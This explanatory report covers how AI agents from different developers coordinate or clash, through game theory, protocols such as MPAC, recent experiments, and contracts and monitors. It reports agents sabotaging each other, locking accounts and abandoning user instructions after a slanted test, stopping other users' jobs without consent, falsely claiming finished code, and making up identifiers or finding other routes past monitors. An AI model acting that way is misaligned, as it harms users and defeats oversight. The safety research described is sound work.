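Ships have had a rule for this for much longer. Under the international collision regulations, when two power-driven ships cross, the one that sees the other on its starboard (right) side must give way. The other must keep its course and speed. It may act if the first ship clearly isn't giving way, and must act once the first ship can no longer prevent a collision alone. Which ship gives way depends on how they happen to meet, so over many encounters each gives way about as often as it would with a coin toss. In May 2026, the UN's shipping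 agency, the IMO, adopted a safety code for cargo ships that steer themselves or have remote operators. According to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), these ships must also comply with the agency's existing mandatory rules, which include the collision regulations. The code took effect on a voluntary basis on 1 July 2026, and the agency expects a mandatory version to take effect on 1 January 2032.

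### What counts as a fair split

A fair coin is an obvious solution only if the game is the same for both sides. Suppose A loses 1 by yielding and B loses 3. If a coin decides who yields, A loses 0.5 on average and B loses 1.5. If A always yields, the total loss falls from 2 to 1, but A bears all of it. One developer could reasonably want the smallest total loss, and another could want the agents to yield equally often.

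Stastny and colleagues study this kind of disagreement between agents trained separately by different companies. In their simplest example, two agents each choose B or S, and both get nothing if their choices differ. If both choose B, the first agent gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2.

B gives the higher total reward, 5 instead of 4. S is better for the worse-off agent, who gets 2 instead of 1. A fair coin flip between B and S maximises the product of the two agents' average rewards, which are 3 and 1.5. Each choice follows from an impartial principle, one that would recommend the same thing if the agents swapped places.

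Impartial principles can still rule out some demands. If one option gave the agents payoffs of 15 and 10 and another gave them 1 and 11, the second agent might prefer the second option, but no impartial principle would recommend it.

### When separately trained agents met

Stastny and colleagues tested agents in four games. Two of the games have a single obvious way to cooperate. One is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. The other is the Coin Game, in which two players, each with its own colour, move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for any coin it takes but loses 2 whenever the other player takes a coin of its colour, so both do best if each collects only its own.

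In the other two games, players can disagree about what is fair. In one, they repeatedly choose between B and S. The other is a version of the Coin Game with shared coins, which the players can collect only by stepping on them together, and private coins, which only one player can take. Collecting every shared coin gives the highest total but benefits one player more. A fairer arrangement sometimes lets the other player take a private coin.

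The researchers trained agents with two methods. In the first, LOLA, an agent accounts for how its behaviour will change what the other agent learns. In the second, a form of tit-for-tat, the designer chooses a principle, such as "maximise the total reward". The agent learns to cooperate according to that principle and punishes the other agent if it seems to be cheating.

Agents that had trained together generally cooperated in all four games. Agents paired from separate training runs also usually cooperated in the two games with one obvious form of cooperation. In the other two games, they did slightly worse if they followed the same principle and usually much worse if they followed different ones.

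Training agents with the same method, LOLA, didn't guarantee a shared convention, even though the agents had no built-in principle to disagree about. In the game with options B and S, some training runs settled on B and others on S, so agents from different runs could choose different options.

The next table shows how the tit-for-tat agents scored in the modified Coin Game. A score of 1 means the result was the best possible under at least one of the two principles, and 0 means cooperation failed completely. "Fairness" here means maximising the total reward minus a penalty for inequality.

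| | Second agent: highest total | Second agent: fairness | Second agent: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: highest total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **First agent: fairness** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **First agent: accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Two agents with different principles scored either 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent had which principle. In the low-scoring pairing, each agent probably had the principle that favoured it. The player who gained less from the shared coins took private ones to even out the gains, and the other mistook this for cheating and punished it. In the high-scoring pairing, each agent was willing to accept less than the other would have allowed. These cases resemble "both hold" and "both yield" in the game with opposite conventions.

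### The price of being flexible

The last row and column of the table show agents that accept more than one principle, a remedy that Stastny and colleagues tried. If such an agent sees the other following a different acceptable principle, it picks again from its own list instead of punishing. Making the first agent flexible raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.91. In the game with options B and S, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no principle in common.

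But a flexible agent is easy to exploit. If one agent accepts either principle and the other accepts only fairness, they end up with fairness every time. A developer who expects to meet flexible agents therefore has a reason to build a stubborn one, and if both developers do this, their agents fail to cooperate. The developers thus face the same hold-or-yield game when they decide how to train their agents.

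Stastny and colleagues show that this trade-off can't be completely avoided. Suppose the first agent insists on B and the second on S, and neither can be exploited. On average, the first can then get at most 2 per round and the second at most 1, which is no more than each would have got by accepting the other's preferred option. An agent that did better than this against a stubborn opponent would give that opponent a reason to stay stubborn.

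These experiments used small games, and each agent knew exactly what the other wanted. Real companies might conceal or exaggerate what they would lose by giving way, which would make agreement harder. On the other hand, the agents couldn't discuss their disagreement, whereas language-model agents can.

### Programs that read each other

Each agent can also make its choice depend on the other's. According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), Nigel Howard studied such conditional commitments in 1971, but in his version only one player at a time could use them. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz let both players use them by having each submit a computer program that can read the other's program before choosing an action.

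*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) formally defines program equilibrium for games in which players choose programs instead of actions and their rewards depend on what the programs do. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

Tennenholtz showed that players can cooperate even in a one-time prisoner's dilemma if they act through programs that can read each other's code. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and cheats if it isn't. Neither gains by submitting a different program, because the other's program would then cheat.

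The same idea works for hold-or-yield, with a shared coin to give the two identical programs different roles. If the programs match, they follow the coin and each player loses 0.5 on average. The difficult part is deciding what the program should do when the other one is different:

| Response to a different program | Least a rival can lose by switching to one | Average loss if both programs respond this way by mistake |
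|---|---|---|
| Always hold | 1 | 100 each |
| Always yield | 0 | 1 each |
| Hold 1% of the time | 1 | 1 each |

Always holding against a different program deters a rival from switching, because the rival would lose at least 1 instead of 0.5. But if two developers try to submit the same program and one adds an extra space, each program detects a difference, so both hold and collide. Always yielding prevents that accident but lets a rival take advantage by submitting a program that always holds. Holding 1% of the time is enough to deter the rival, and after an accidental mismatch the programs collide only once in 10,000 encounters. This design is much better, though it still leads to a collision 1% of the time against a rival that always holds.

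### Objections and replies

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes the early constructions as brittle because they need an exact match. Later researchers used a looser condition, "cooperate if I can verify that you will cooperate", which different programs can satisfy. But if each program verifies this by running the other, neither may ever finish. The formal definition therefore considers only sets of programs that are certain to stop when they run against each other.

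Program equilibrium also doesn't determine who should yield. Any pair of actions that was an equilibrium in the original game is still one when the players submit programs, so "always hold" against "always yield" is a program equilibrium. Readable programs make a fair arrangement possible, but developers still have to agree on one. *Policy-Conditioned Policies* mentions a partial remedy by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, who look for restrictions on commitments that are guaranteed to leave neither side worse off.

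A more basic objection is that rivals rarely show each other their code. Critch and colleagues (2022) reply in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that ordinary equilibria already require players to know a good deal about each other's intentions. Players that open could often reveal commitments instead and reach a better result. This is a good reply when the players can talk beforehand, but an equilibrium can also come from a long-established convention, without anyone revealing how their agent works.

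Even published code may be impossible to interpret. A neural network is a program, but a rival can't learn when it will yield by reading its numbers. Verification tools can check precise properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons each, but the networks behind today's language models are vastly larger. A developer could instead publish a short program that makes only the hold-or-yield decision. A rival could read that easily, but would still need evidence that the agent runs the program and obeys it.

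## How do AI agents from different developers behave when their tasks collide?

A language-model agent plans a step, carries it out with software tools, checks the result and plans the next one. These agents can message each other in ordinary language, and they increasingly share code, calendars and budgets with agents that work for other people. Researchers have begun to test what happens when the agents' tasks conflict, mostly using copies of one model. The few tests that pair models from different developers mostly use games.

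### Two sensible rules and no deal

Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, give a hypothetical example in which one agent sells licences to an author's work and another wants to buy one. The seller's agent offers a discount only after three refusals, but the buyer's agent stops negotiating after two. The agents make no deal, even if the discounted price would have suited both sides.

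Each rule makes sense by itself and would work with a different partner. Waiting stops buyers from getting a discount just by refusing once, and leaving early saves time with sellers who won't lower their price. But the agents can agree on the discounted price only if the buyer's number is larger than the seller's, and neither developer can check that alone. As with clashing conventions about who yields, the fault appears only when the two agents meet. Jurcys and Fenwick add that agents can run thousands of negotiations at once, so a mismatch can repeat many times before anyone notices.

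The agents could try to solve the problem by talking, but the seller's agent has a reason to ignore a warning that the buyer's agent will leave after one more refusal. A buyer's agent that would have stayed can send the same warning to get the discount sooner. A TCAS message such as "do not pass above" is easier to trust because neither aircraft gains by misleading the other about its direction.

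### What the existing protocols settle

Agents already have two common protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives an agent a standard way to find and use tools such as file systems and databases. Agent2Agent (A2A), from Google, lets one agent hand a task to another and receive the result.

Qian, Fang and Li (2026) argue in *MPAC* that MCP and A2A both assume a single principal, one person or organisation that all the agents act for. MCP doesn't cover what should happen when two agents use the same tool at the same moment. Qian and colleagues describe A2A as a protocol in which one agent decides who does what and settles any disagreement.

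In one example, two engineers, Alice and Bob, each have a coding agent that can edit the same code. Alice's agent tries to fix a login bug in two files, while Bob's tries to remove duplicated code from those two files and a third. Neither agent reports to the other. One may overwrite the other's work, or their changes may combine without any visible conflict but still not work together.

### How MPAC handles a conflict

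Qian and colleagues propose a third protocol for such cases, the Multi-Principal Agent Coordination Protocol (MPAC), which they released as a draft in April 2026. It has 21 types of message: six for running a session, five for announcing plans, five for making changes, four for conflicts and one for errors. A program called the coordinator receives the messages and puts them in order. A conflict between Alice's and Bob's agents would go like this:

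1. Each agent joins the session and identifies itself. The coordinator replies with the session's rules and the agent's role.
2. Before changing anything, each agent announces its aim, the files it will touch, its priority and how long the plan remains valid.
3. The coordinator finds two files on both lists and sends a conflict report, which states the type of conflict and how serious it is.
4. Each agent replies that it has seen the report, accepts it or disputes it, and can give reasons in ordinary language.
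5. If they can't agree, either side can pass the dispute to an arbiter, who may be a human.
6. If nobody resolves the dispute before a deadline, the coordinator freezes the two files and rejects any change to them.
7. When an agent submits a change, it includes a digital fingerprint of the version it worked from. If another agent has changed the file since then, the coordinator rejects the submission, and the agent has to start again from the new version.

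For work between organisations, Qian and colleagues recommend a stricter mode in which the coordinator must approve each change before the agent makes it.

Agents can usually freeze a dispute over files, unlike one between aircraft. A freeze makes a failure to agree much less harmful, but it also weakens the reason to yield. In the hold-or-yield game, if a freeze harmed each side a tenth as much as a collision, agents choosing at random would fail to agree 100 times as often. MPAC makes a dispute visible and contains it, but the agents or an arbiter still have to decide who goes first.

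### What the MPAC tests measured

Qian and colleagues ran the login example with two agents, both using Anthropic's Claude. Without seeing the other's answer, each agent concluded that the security fix should go first. Bob's agent then submitted changes based on the old files. The coordinator rejected them, and the agent redid its work on top of Alice's fix.

In another test, three Claude agents reviewed related parts of one proposed code change. With MPAC they finished in 27 seconds, compared with 132 seconds when they worked one after another with a human in between. The time they spent waiting for each other or redoing work fell from 69 seconds to 3.

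This was a single run, and much of the gain probably came from working in parallel. In the slower arrangement, the agents needed 63 seconds of thinking time in total, which three agents working at once could in principle have finished in 21 seconds without any protocol. The test didn't include agents working in parallel without MPAC, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from MPAC itself.

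The researchers also wrote the software in two programming languages, and the two versions exchanged 14 messages without a mismatch. In another 66 tests, the researchers tried to break the rules, for example by having an agent appoint itself arbiter. But the same team wrote both versions, and none of the tests mixed models from different developers.

MPAC compares only the files that agents list. If Alice's change to one file breaks code that Bob's agent is writing in another, the coordinator detects no overlap. The design also depends on an honest coordinator, so rival companies would have to agree on who runs it.

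*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. MPAC suits the second situation. On the open internet, two agents may meet without their developers having agreed on a coordinator.

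### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, so no outcome could satisfy all three. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each of several models, for up to four hours at a time.

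With every model, the agents soon treated each other's changes as deliberate obstruction. They sabotaged each other's work and protected their own, for example by shutting down the others' programs and locking their accounts. Some conflicts never ended. Others ended when one agent shut the others out, when all but one gave up, or when all three accepted a truce.

Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of these one agent had first locked the others out and later let them back in. More capable models weren't reliably less forceful, and Anthropic notes that they can take forceful action faster.

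A truce between agents may not serve their users. In many successful runs, the agents explained their conflicting instructions and asked a human to step in. But in several Mythos 5 runs, they agreed to keep whichever version of the program performed best. The agent using Rust, a fast language, looked for a test that seemed neutral but that Rust would probably win. The losing agents then handed over the program and abandoned their users' instructions. If those users had been rival companies, they might have objected to the test and to their agents' decision to accept it.

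Since all three agents in a run were copies of the same model, we can't use the 98% figure to predict what would happen if a Mythos 5 agent met a model that tends to settle conflicts by force.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies milder conflicts, in which several users share a resource too limited for all of them but a reasonable compromise exists. It compares a single agent acting for every user with teams in which each user has their own agent, across 77 scenarios.

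In one group of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget. In another, four programmers each wanted a correction included in a software release, but there wasn't time to test all four. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, which meant moving another patient and finding that patient a new time. The table compares the results for two Claude models when the separate agents could exchange messages:

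| | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget:** value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| **Software release:** value of included corrections, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| **Clinic:** urgent patient booked in time and moved patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

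In the fourth group, people ordered food or booked a trip together, and one of them made a special request. The single agent honoured that request about twice as often as the teams did.

In the computing test, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. The agents that did act often spent the budget on work they never finished.

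Models also differed in how they treated other users' jobs. Agents running GPT or Qwen models stopped or shrank another agent's jobs without its consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with more of this interference usually had higher total scores, so it may have helped the group even though it hurt the users whose jobs were stopped or shrunk. An Opus 5 agent's user might therefore lose out if the agent shared a budget with a GPT agent. Paliskara and colleagues didn't test this, because each of their teams used a single model.

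Using a single agent for everyone isn't always an option, because rival companies may refuse to give one agent all their requests, just as satellite operators were unlikely to disclose confidential details to a central authority. But separate agents could do well without a leader if they had a shared rule. In the software-release test, Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's order of priority achieved about 97% of the best possible value, more than the single agent did.

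### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of one language model often make the same choice, even when they need to make different ones. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 copies of a model started working together on a game, and 18 of them gave their separate branches of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. In one run, the system received 2.4 million of their automatic requests and accepted 117.

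Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, measured the cost of such crowding. Sixteen copies of a model each had one job and could send it to either of two servers. Server A could finish six jobs per round and server B two. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, when the agents could see how many requests each server had received, all 12 groups did the same thing:

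| Round | Agents' choices | Jobs finished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 16 choose A | 6 |
| 2 | The remaining 10 all switch to B | 2 |
| 3 | The remaining 8 all return to A | 6 |

The servers could have finished all 16 jobs in two rounds, but two jobs were still waiting after three. Agents that couldn't see the request counts finished sooner. The counts were correct, but every agent that saw them reacted in the same way.

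The researchers also tested what happened after server A had broken down and recovered. Once nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 saw proof that A was working again, all nine chose it. A finished six of the nine jobs while B stayed idle, so each agent had a two-in-three chance of success. Any one of them would have been certain to succeed by switching to B.

Ezaki and colleagues then gave each agent a number without telling it how to use it. With two models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, agents given different numbers spread out more across the servers and finished more jobs than agents given the same number. The numbers worked rather like the transponder addresses that break ties between aircraft.

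### Does talking in ordinary language help?

Messages helped in the computing test, where Opus 5 teams reached 30% of the best possible value when they could talk and 7% when they couldn't. But in the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81% of cases without direct messages and in 69.5% with them. All the clinic agents could read shared patient notes and a calendar, so teams without direct messages could still share information.

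Coding agents show a similar split. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks based on real open-source software. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same code. The features were compatible but often required changes in the same places. The agents worked on separate copies of the code and could message each other at any time.

Pairs of coding agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features. Messages between the agents reduced conflicting edits to the same lines but did not significantly change how often both features worked. Agents would agree on who edited which lines, then make incompatible assumptions about what the code should do.

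Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand. In 42%, an agent had learned of its partner's plan but carried on as if the partner wouldn't follow it. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, for example by reporting that it had added code that wasn't there. The partner couldn't check because it had no access to that agent's copy of the code. Poor communication, such as leaving a direct question unanswered, caused the remaining 26%.

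These models are more than a year old, and newer ones are better at combining their work. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, 80 copies of Opus 4.6 proposed 980 code changes over 12 hours and completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, but largely by keeping each agent in its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and combined most of their changes.

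Even a clear message can be useless if it arrives too late. In the group orders that Paliskara and colleagues studied, the special request was sent to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of runs, but that agent received it before ordering in only 47% to 67%. When the researchers reran failed orders and blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of the reruns, compared with 46% without the block. Another Claude model, acting as judge, found that Claude agents also made claims about a person that their information didn't support in more than half of these group runs.

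Early and specific messages were the most useful. In *CooperBench*, edits clashed in 29% of runs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn, and in 52% of the other runs. Successful pairs also named more files and line numbers. TCAS messages are similar in that they state one restriction, arrive before the pilot acts and leave little room for interpretation. Agents can express far more in ordinary language, but they may still read a message too late or break a promise.

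### When the models come from different developers

In all the experiments described so far, each group consisted of copies of one model. Paliskara, Ezaki, Khatua and their colleagues tested models from several developers, but only one at a time. Anthropic used only Claude, as did Qian and colleagues.

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports some of the best results for mixed pairs. Models wrote programs to play cooperative games, and programs by different developers' models worked well together in two of them, Overcooked V2 and Yokai. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were the highest-scoring pair, but some other pairs did worse than a program playing with a copy of itself.

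*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested six mixed-model teams, five of which combined different model families. All six coordinated worse than the same models did when teamed with copies of themselves, by an average of 3.3 percentage points, although most of the mixed teams did better on parts of the task that needed no coordination.

The partner mattered more in *GPTNT* (2026), which uses a game where one player defuses a bomb with help from another who has the manual. A Claude Sonnet model defused the bomb in 39% of games with a copy of itself and 41% with Google's Gemini, but only 21% to 33% with other partners. Some of those partners may simply have been worse at reading the manual.

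Two smaller tests are less informative. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams that mixed Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini scored higher at the card game Hanabi than teams of one model alone, but lower than teams of the other. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) found no clear difference between pairs from the same developer and pairs from different developers, but only one of its three pairs came from a single developer, which is too few to detect a difference.

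Whether mixing agents from different developers helps probably depends on whether the agents need to make the same choice or different ones. Suppose two copies of one agent each choose "up" 90% of the time. They make the same choice 82% of the time, which is good if they need to match and bad if they need to differ. If one agent chooses "up" 90% of the time and another developer's agent does so 10% of the time, they match only 18% of the time.

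*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models from the same family coordinated better in games without messages. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), by contrast, identical agents got stuck because each predicted that the other would do exactly what it did. Replacing one agent with a capable model from another family improved results for every standard method tested, while replacing it with a weaker model from the same family made no significant improvement.

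Mixing models may also help more when the two sides' goals conflict. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) found that when conflict was greatest in its negotiations, every mixed pair did better than two copies of its stronger member. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini together achieved 79.8% joint efficiency, a measure of how well the pair did overall. The advantage shrank as the goals became more compatible, and weaker models began to hold back stronger partners. These results are encouraging, but they come from small negotiations between older models, which didn't share control of a program for four hours as the agents in Anthropic's experiment did.

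*Theory of Scene* also tested a method that doesn't depend on the models being different, in which each agent looks for a convention in the situation that both can see, then follows it. It worked equally well with a partner from another family and with the weaker partner, as long as that partner could read the situation and apply the same rule. Both agents had to use the method, just as two aircraft that coordinate without messages need compatible rules and matching data.

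## What guarantee could be given for agents from different developers?

When a developer promises that an agent is safe to use alongside another company's agent, the promise could mean at least four things. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, with an example of what each one leaves open:

| Guarantee | What it promises | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The agent follows the protocol | The protocol is faulty: at exactly equal height, "climb unless you are lower" sends both aircraft up |
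| Compatibility | Agents that follow the protocol choose compatible actions | One aircraft climbs and the other descends, but they start too late |
| Safety | Compatible actions lead to a safe outcome | One pilot ignores the advisory, as at Überlingen |
| Fault tolerance | The outcome stays safe when one side fails | Both sides fail at once |

Evidence for one guarantee is easily mistaken for evidence of a stronger one. Two versions of MPAC, the protocol for agents with different principals, exchanged 14 messages without a mismatch. This suggests that both versions comply with the protocol, but it doesn't show that the agents' changes to the code would work together.

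### Promises that depend on each other

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes an agent that issues refunds under an assume-guarantee contract, a promise that holds only under stated conditions. The agent guarantees to stay within the authorised limit and assumes that a separate service supplies valid information about it. If a refund is too large, the contract helps show who was at fault. The paper treats other agents as part of an agent's environment, so the assumptions in one company's contract can include promises by another company's agent.

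*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) describes the simplest way to join two contracts. Suppose one agent guarantees that there will be no double bookings as long as a second agent makes changes only in the morning. If the second agent guarantees to make changes only in the morning, whatever anyone else does, there will be no double bookings.

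A guarantee is harder to give when each agent's promise depends on what the other does. Suppose both agents promise, "I will leave the calendar alone as long as you do." They could still both change it at the same moment without breaking their promises, because each promise applied only while the other agent held back.

The solution is to make each promise depend only on the past: "At each step, I will leave the calendar alone if you have left it alone at every earlier step." The first step has no earlier steps, so both agents must leave the calendar alone. They must then do the same at the second step, and the same argument applies to every later step, so neither agent ever touches the calendar. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that rules for combining circular contracts rely on induction, often over time, as here.

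Each agent's promises must also satisfy the assumptions behind the other agents' guarantees. The worst-case proofs for aircraft fail this requirement when both aircraft rely on them, because each aircraft's strategy breaks the assumption behind the other's proof. The same requirement applies when a company chains several safety controls. According to *CONTINUITY* (2026), the starting point or a valid earlier control must establish every guarantee that a later control requires.

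### Two agents and one calendar

Suppose two companies' agents, A and B, both sell rooms at a conference centre. Each reads the centre's calendar, decides on a change and writes it back. If both do this at once, they may sell the same room twice, so their developers agree on three rules:

1. Before changing anything, an agent sends the other a claim that states when it will end. The agent waits 5 seconds, may then make changes for 30 seconds, and must stop.
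2. An agent that has received a claim doesn't make its own until that claim has ended.
3. If both agents make claims before hearing from each other, the one with the lower registration number keeps its claim. The other withdraws and waits for that claim to end.

If both agents follow the rules, every message arrives within 2 seconds, and the two clocks agree, at most one agent can make changes at a time.

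To prove this, take one claim from each agent. If the later claimant had already received the earlier claim, rule 2 made it wait until that claim ended, so the two periods can't overlap.

Otherwise, the two claims were made less than 2 seconds apart, because a claim takes at most 2 seconds to arrive. The later claim also arrives within 2 seconds, so both agents know about both claims within 4 seconds of the first. Neither has changed anything yet, because each waits 5 seconds. They apply rule 3 to the same two numbers, so exactly one withdraws.

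The proof fails if a message goes missing. In this example, A has the lower number:

| Seconds | Both messages arrive | A's claim goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A makes a claim | A makes a claim |
| 1 | B makes a claim | B makes a claim |
| 2 | B receives A's claim and withdraws | B hears nothing |
| 3 | A receives B's claim and keeps its own | A receives B's claim and keeps its own |
| 5 | A starts making changes | A starts making changes |
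| 6 | | B starts making changes too |

A wrong clock can have the same effect. Suppose A makes a claim at 10:00:00 that ends at 10:00:35, and B's clock is 20 seconds fast. B receives the claim and waits until its own clock shows 10:00:35, when the correct time is 10:00:15. It then makes its own claim, waits 5 seconds and starts making changes at 10:00:20, when A's claim still has 15 seconds left. The 5-second wait only protects against clock errors of up to 5 seconds.

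In both failures, each agent follows every rule. The rules are sound under the stated assumptions, but the assumptions turn out to be false.

The calendar's own software could prevent both failures by recording one claim at a time and rejecting changes from anyone but the claim's holder. The agents would then share one record and one clock. But both companies would have to trust whoever runs the calendar, and the software wouldn't help if the agents' conflicting actions took place in different systems.

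### Why confirmations are not enough

Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that no number of messages can make two sides certain to act together if any message might be lost. A can't solve this by asking B to confirm, because the confirmation can also be lost, and so can a confirmation of the confirmation.

The usual illustration has two generals on opposite hills. They win if both attack and lose if only one does, and they can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. Suppose some exchange of messages guaranteed that they would attack together, and take the shortest such exchange. The general who sends the last message can't tell whether it arrives, so he must attack either way. The other general must therefore attack even if the message doesn't arrive. The generals could then leave out the last message, which contradicts the assumption that the exchange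 was the shortest. So they can be certain of attacking together only if they need no messages.

The agents that share the calendar only have to avoid acting at the same time, which is easier. They can do this by following a different rule, under which A must receive a promise from B before changing anything: "I will make no changes until you tell me that this claim is finished." B needs the same promise from A.

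If A is making changes, B has promised not to, so they never make changes at the same time. This proof doesn't depend on how long messages take or whether they arrive. If A's request goes missing, A gets no promise and does nothing. If B's promise goes missing, both agents do nothing until A asks again. The developers still need a priority rule, so that two agents that ask at the same time don't block each other.

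The drawback is that the agents can get stuck. If A crashes after B has promised to wait, B waits forever. Putting a time limit on the promise would free B, but safety would again depend on the clocks.

The new rule works because doing nothing is a safe default for a calendar. Two aircraft on a collision course would collide if both waited for permission to climb, so TCAS acts even when it has received no message. Waiting is also unsafe for some software tasks. A patient may urgently need an appointment today, so two clinic agents that each wait for the other could harm the patient. Without a safe default, designers can make failures from lost messages rare but can't rule them out.

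### A small checker around an unverified model

These proofs assume that the agents follow the rules, and nobody can yet prove that a large language model will. One solution is to put a small program, called a monitor, between the model and its tools. For the calendar, the monitor would record promises and reject any change that A tries to make without a promise from B. Developers could verify this short program completely. Compliance would then not depend on the model, as long as all access to the calendar went through the monitor.

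An early example is CaMeL, a 2025 system that prevents untrusted text, such as an email, from changing what an agent does. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a security test, with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

Xiao and colleagues' monitor, ContrAgent, turns contracts into checks on the order, content and number of an agent's tool calls. For example, it can block a refund that exceeds a limit or comes before approval. They tested it on customer-service tasks in seven areas, such as banking and healthcare, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

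| | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 91% | 32% |
| Rules included in the model's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, written instructions blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. This is good evidence that a monitor can enforce compliance without making an agent much less useful.

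Monitors can check only what they can observe. In Xiao and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call. Some worked entirely through the agent's written reply. Similarly, a monitor on the calendar wouldn't stop an agent from lying about how urgently its client needs a room.

Rules that cover several steps are harder to enforce. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds monitors the most practical option but notes that they guarantee only one step or a short series. It also describes models that made up user identifiers to get past a check, or found another unsafe route after a monitor blocked the first. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) adds that rules about past events depend on trustworthy records of where data came from.

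*Soteria* (2026) checks an agent's whole plan before the agent starts, then checks each tool call. On 207 tasks with four models, agents using it broke none of the specified rules and succeeded 1.7 times as often as agents using the best alternatives. But a language model drafts the first version of those rules, so an agent could follow them all and still do something its user didn't want.

A monitor can also check whether a contract's assumptions hold. Păsăreanu and colleagues found 125 groups of similar inputs for which they could prove that the ACAS Xu networks always give the expected advisory. The guarantee doesn't apply to other inputs, so they propose guards that detect those inputs and trigger a fail-safe action, which again requires a safe default.

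### When the agent works for someone else

A company can put a monitor around its own agent, but the other company has no reason to trust that monitor. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a checker that both sides can inspect. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows the agent to send the passport only to the consulate, and requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10.

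The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock. With each tool call, it must supply a mathematical proof that the call keeps to the contract, and the Airlock carries out the call only if the proof is correct. If the agent tries to book a hotel rated 5 because the agency earns a commission there, no valid proof exists, so the Airlock blocks the booking regardless of the agent's motive. When the agent proves that the trip and visa are complete, the Airlock pays the agency automatically, so the family can't withhold the money.

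Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard, so the two sides need to trust only a small checker, the Airlock's other software and the descriptions of what the tools do. Prices and availability may change while the agent prepares its proof, so the proof has to cover every change that the contract's model allows during that time.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds even if the agent is malicious, provided the tool descriptions and other assumptions are correct. But the contract may omit a requirement, such as that the dates of a flight and a hotel match. The researchers also say an evaluation should measure whether agents can find the proofs in time.

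Their framework covers one agent under one contract. If two agents in separate Airlocks spent from the same account, each agent's proof would have to allow for anything the other agent might spend, which could prevent both from buying anything. The agents could avoid this by first claiming separate shares of the money, much as they would claim time on the calendar.

Someone also has to run the checker. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested what happens when whoever runs it cheats, in a simulated town where agents could steal, attack each other and set fire to buildings. All the agents used a Grok model because an earlier simulation with Grok had been especially violent.

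In one study of agents from three organisations, there were no crimes when an honest central host checked the agents' actions. When the host cheated, it allowed 71 crimes by its own organisation's agents and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. The researchers then gave every organisation a copy of a signed record, so that each could check every action for itself. The same attempts to cheat then produced no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs.

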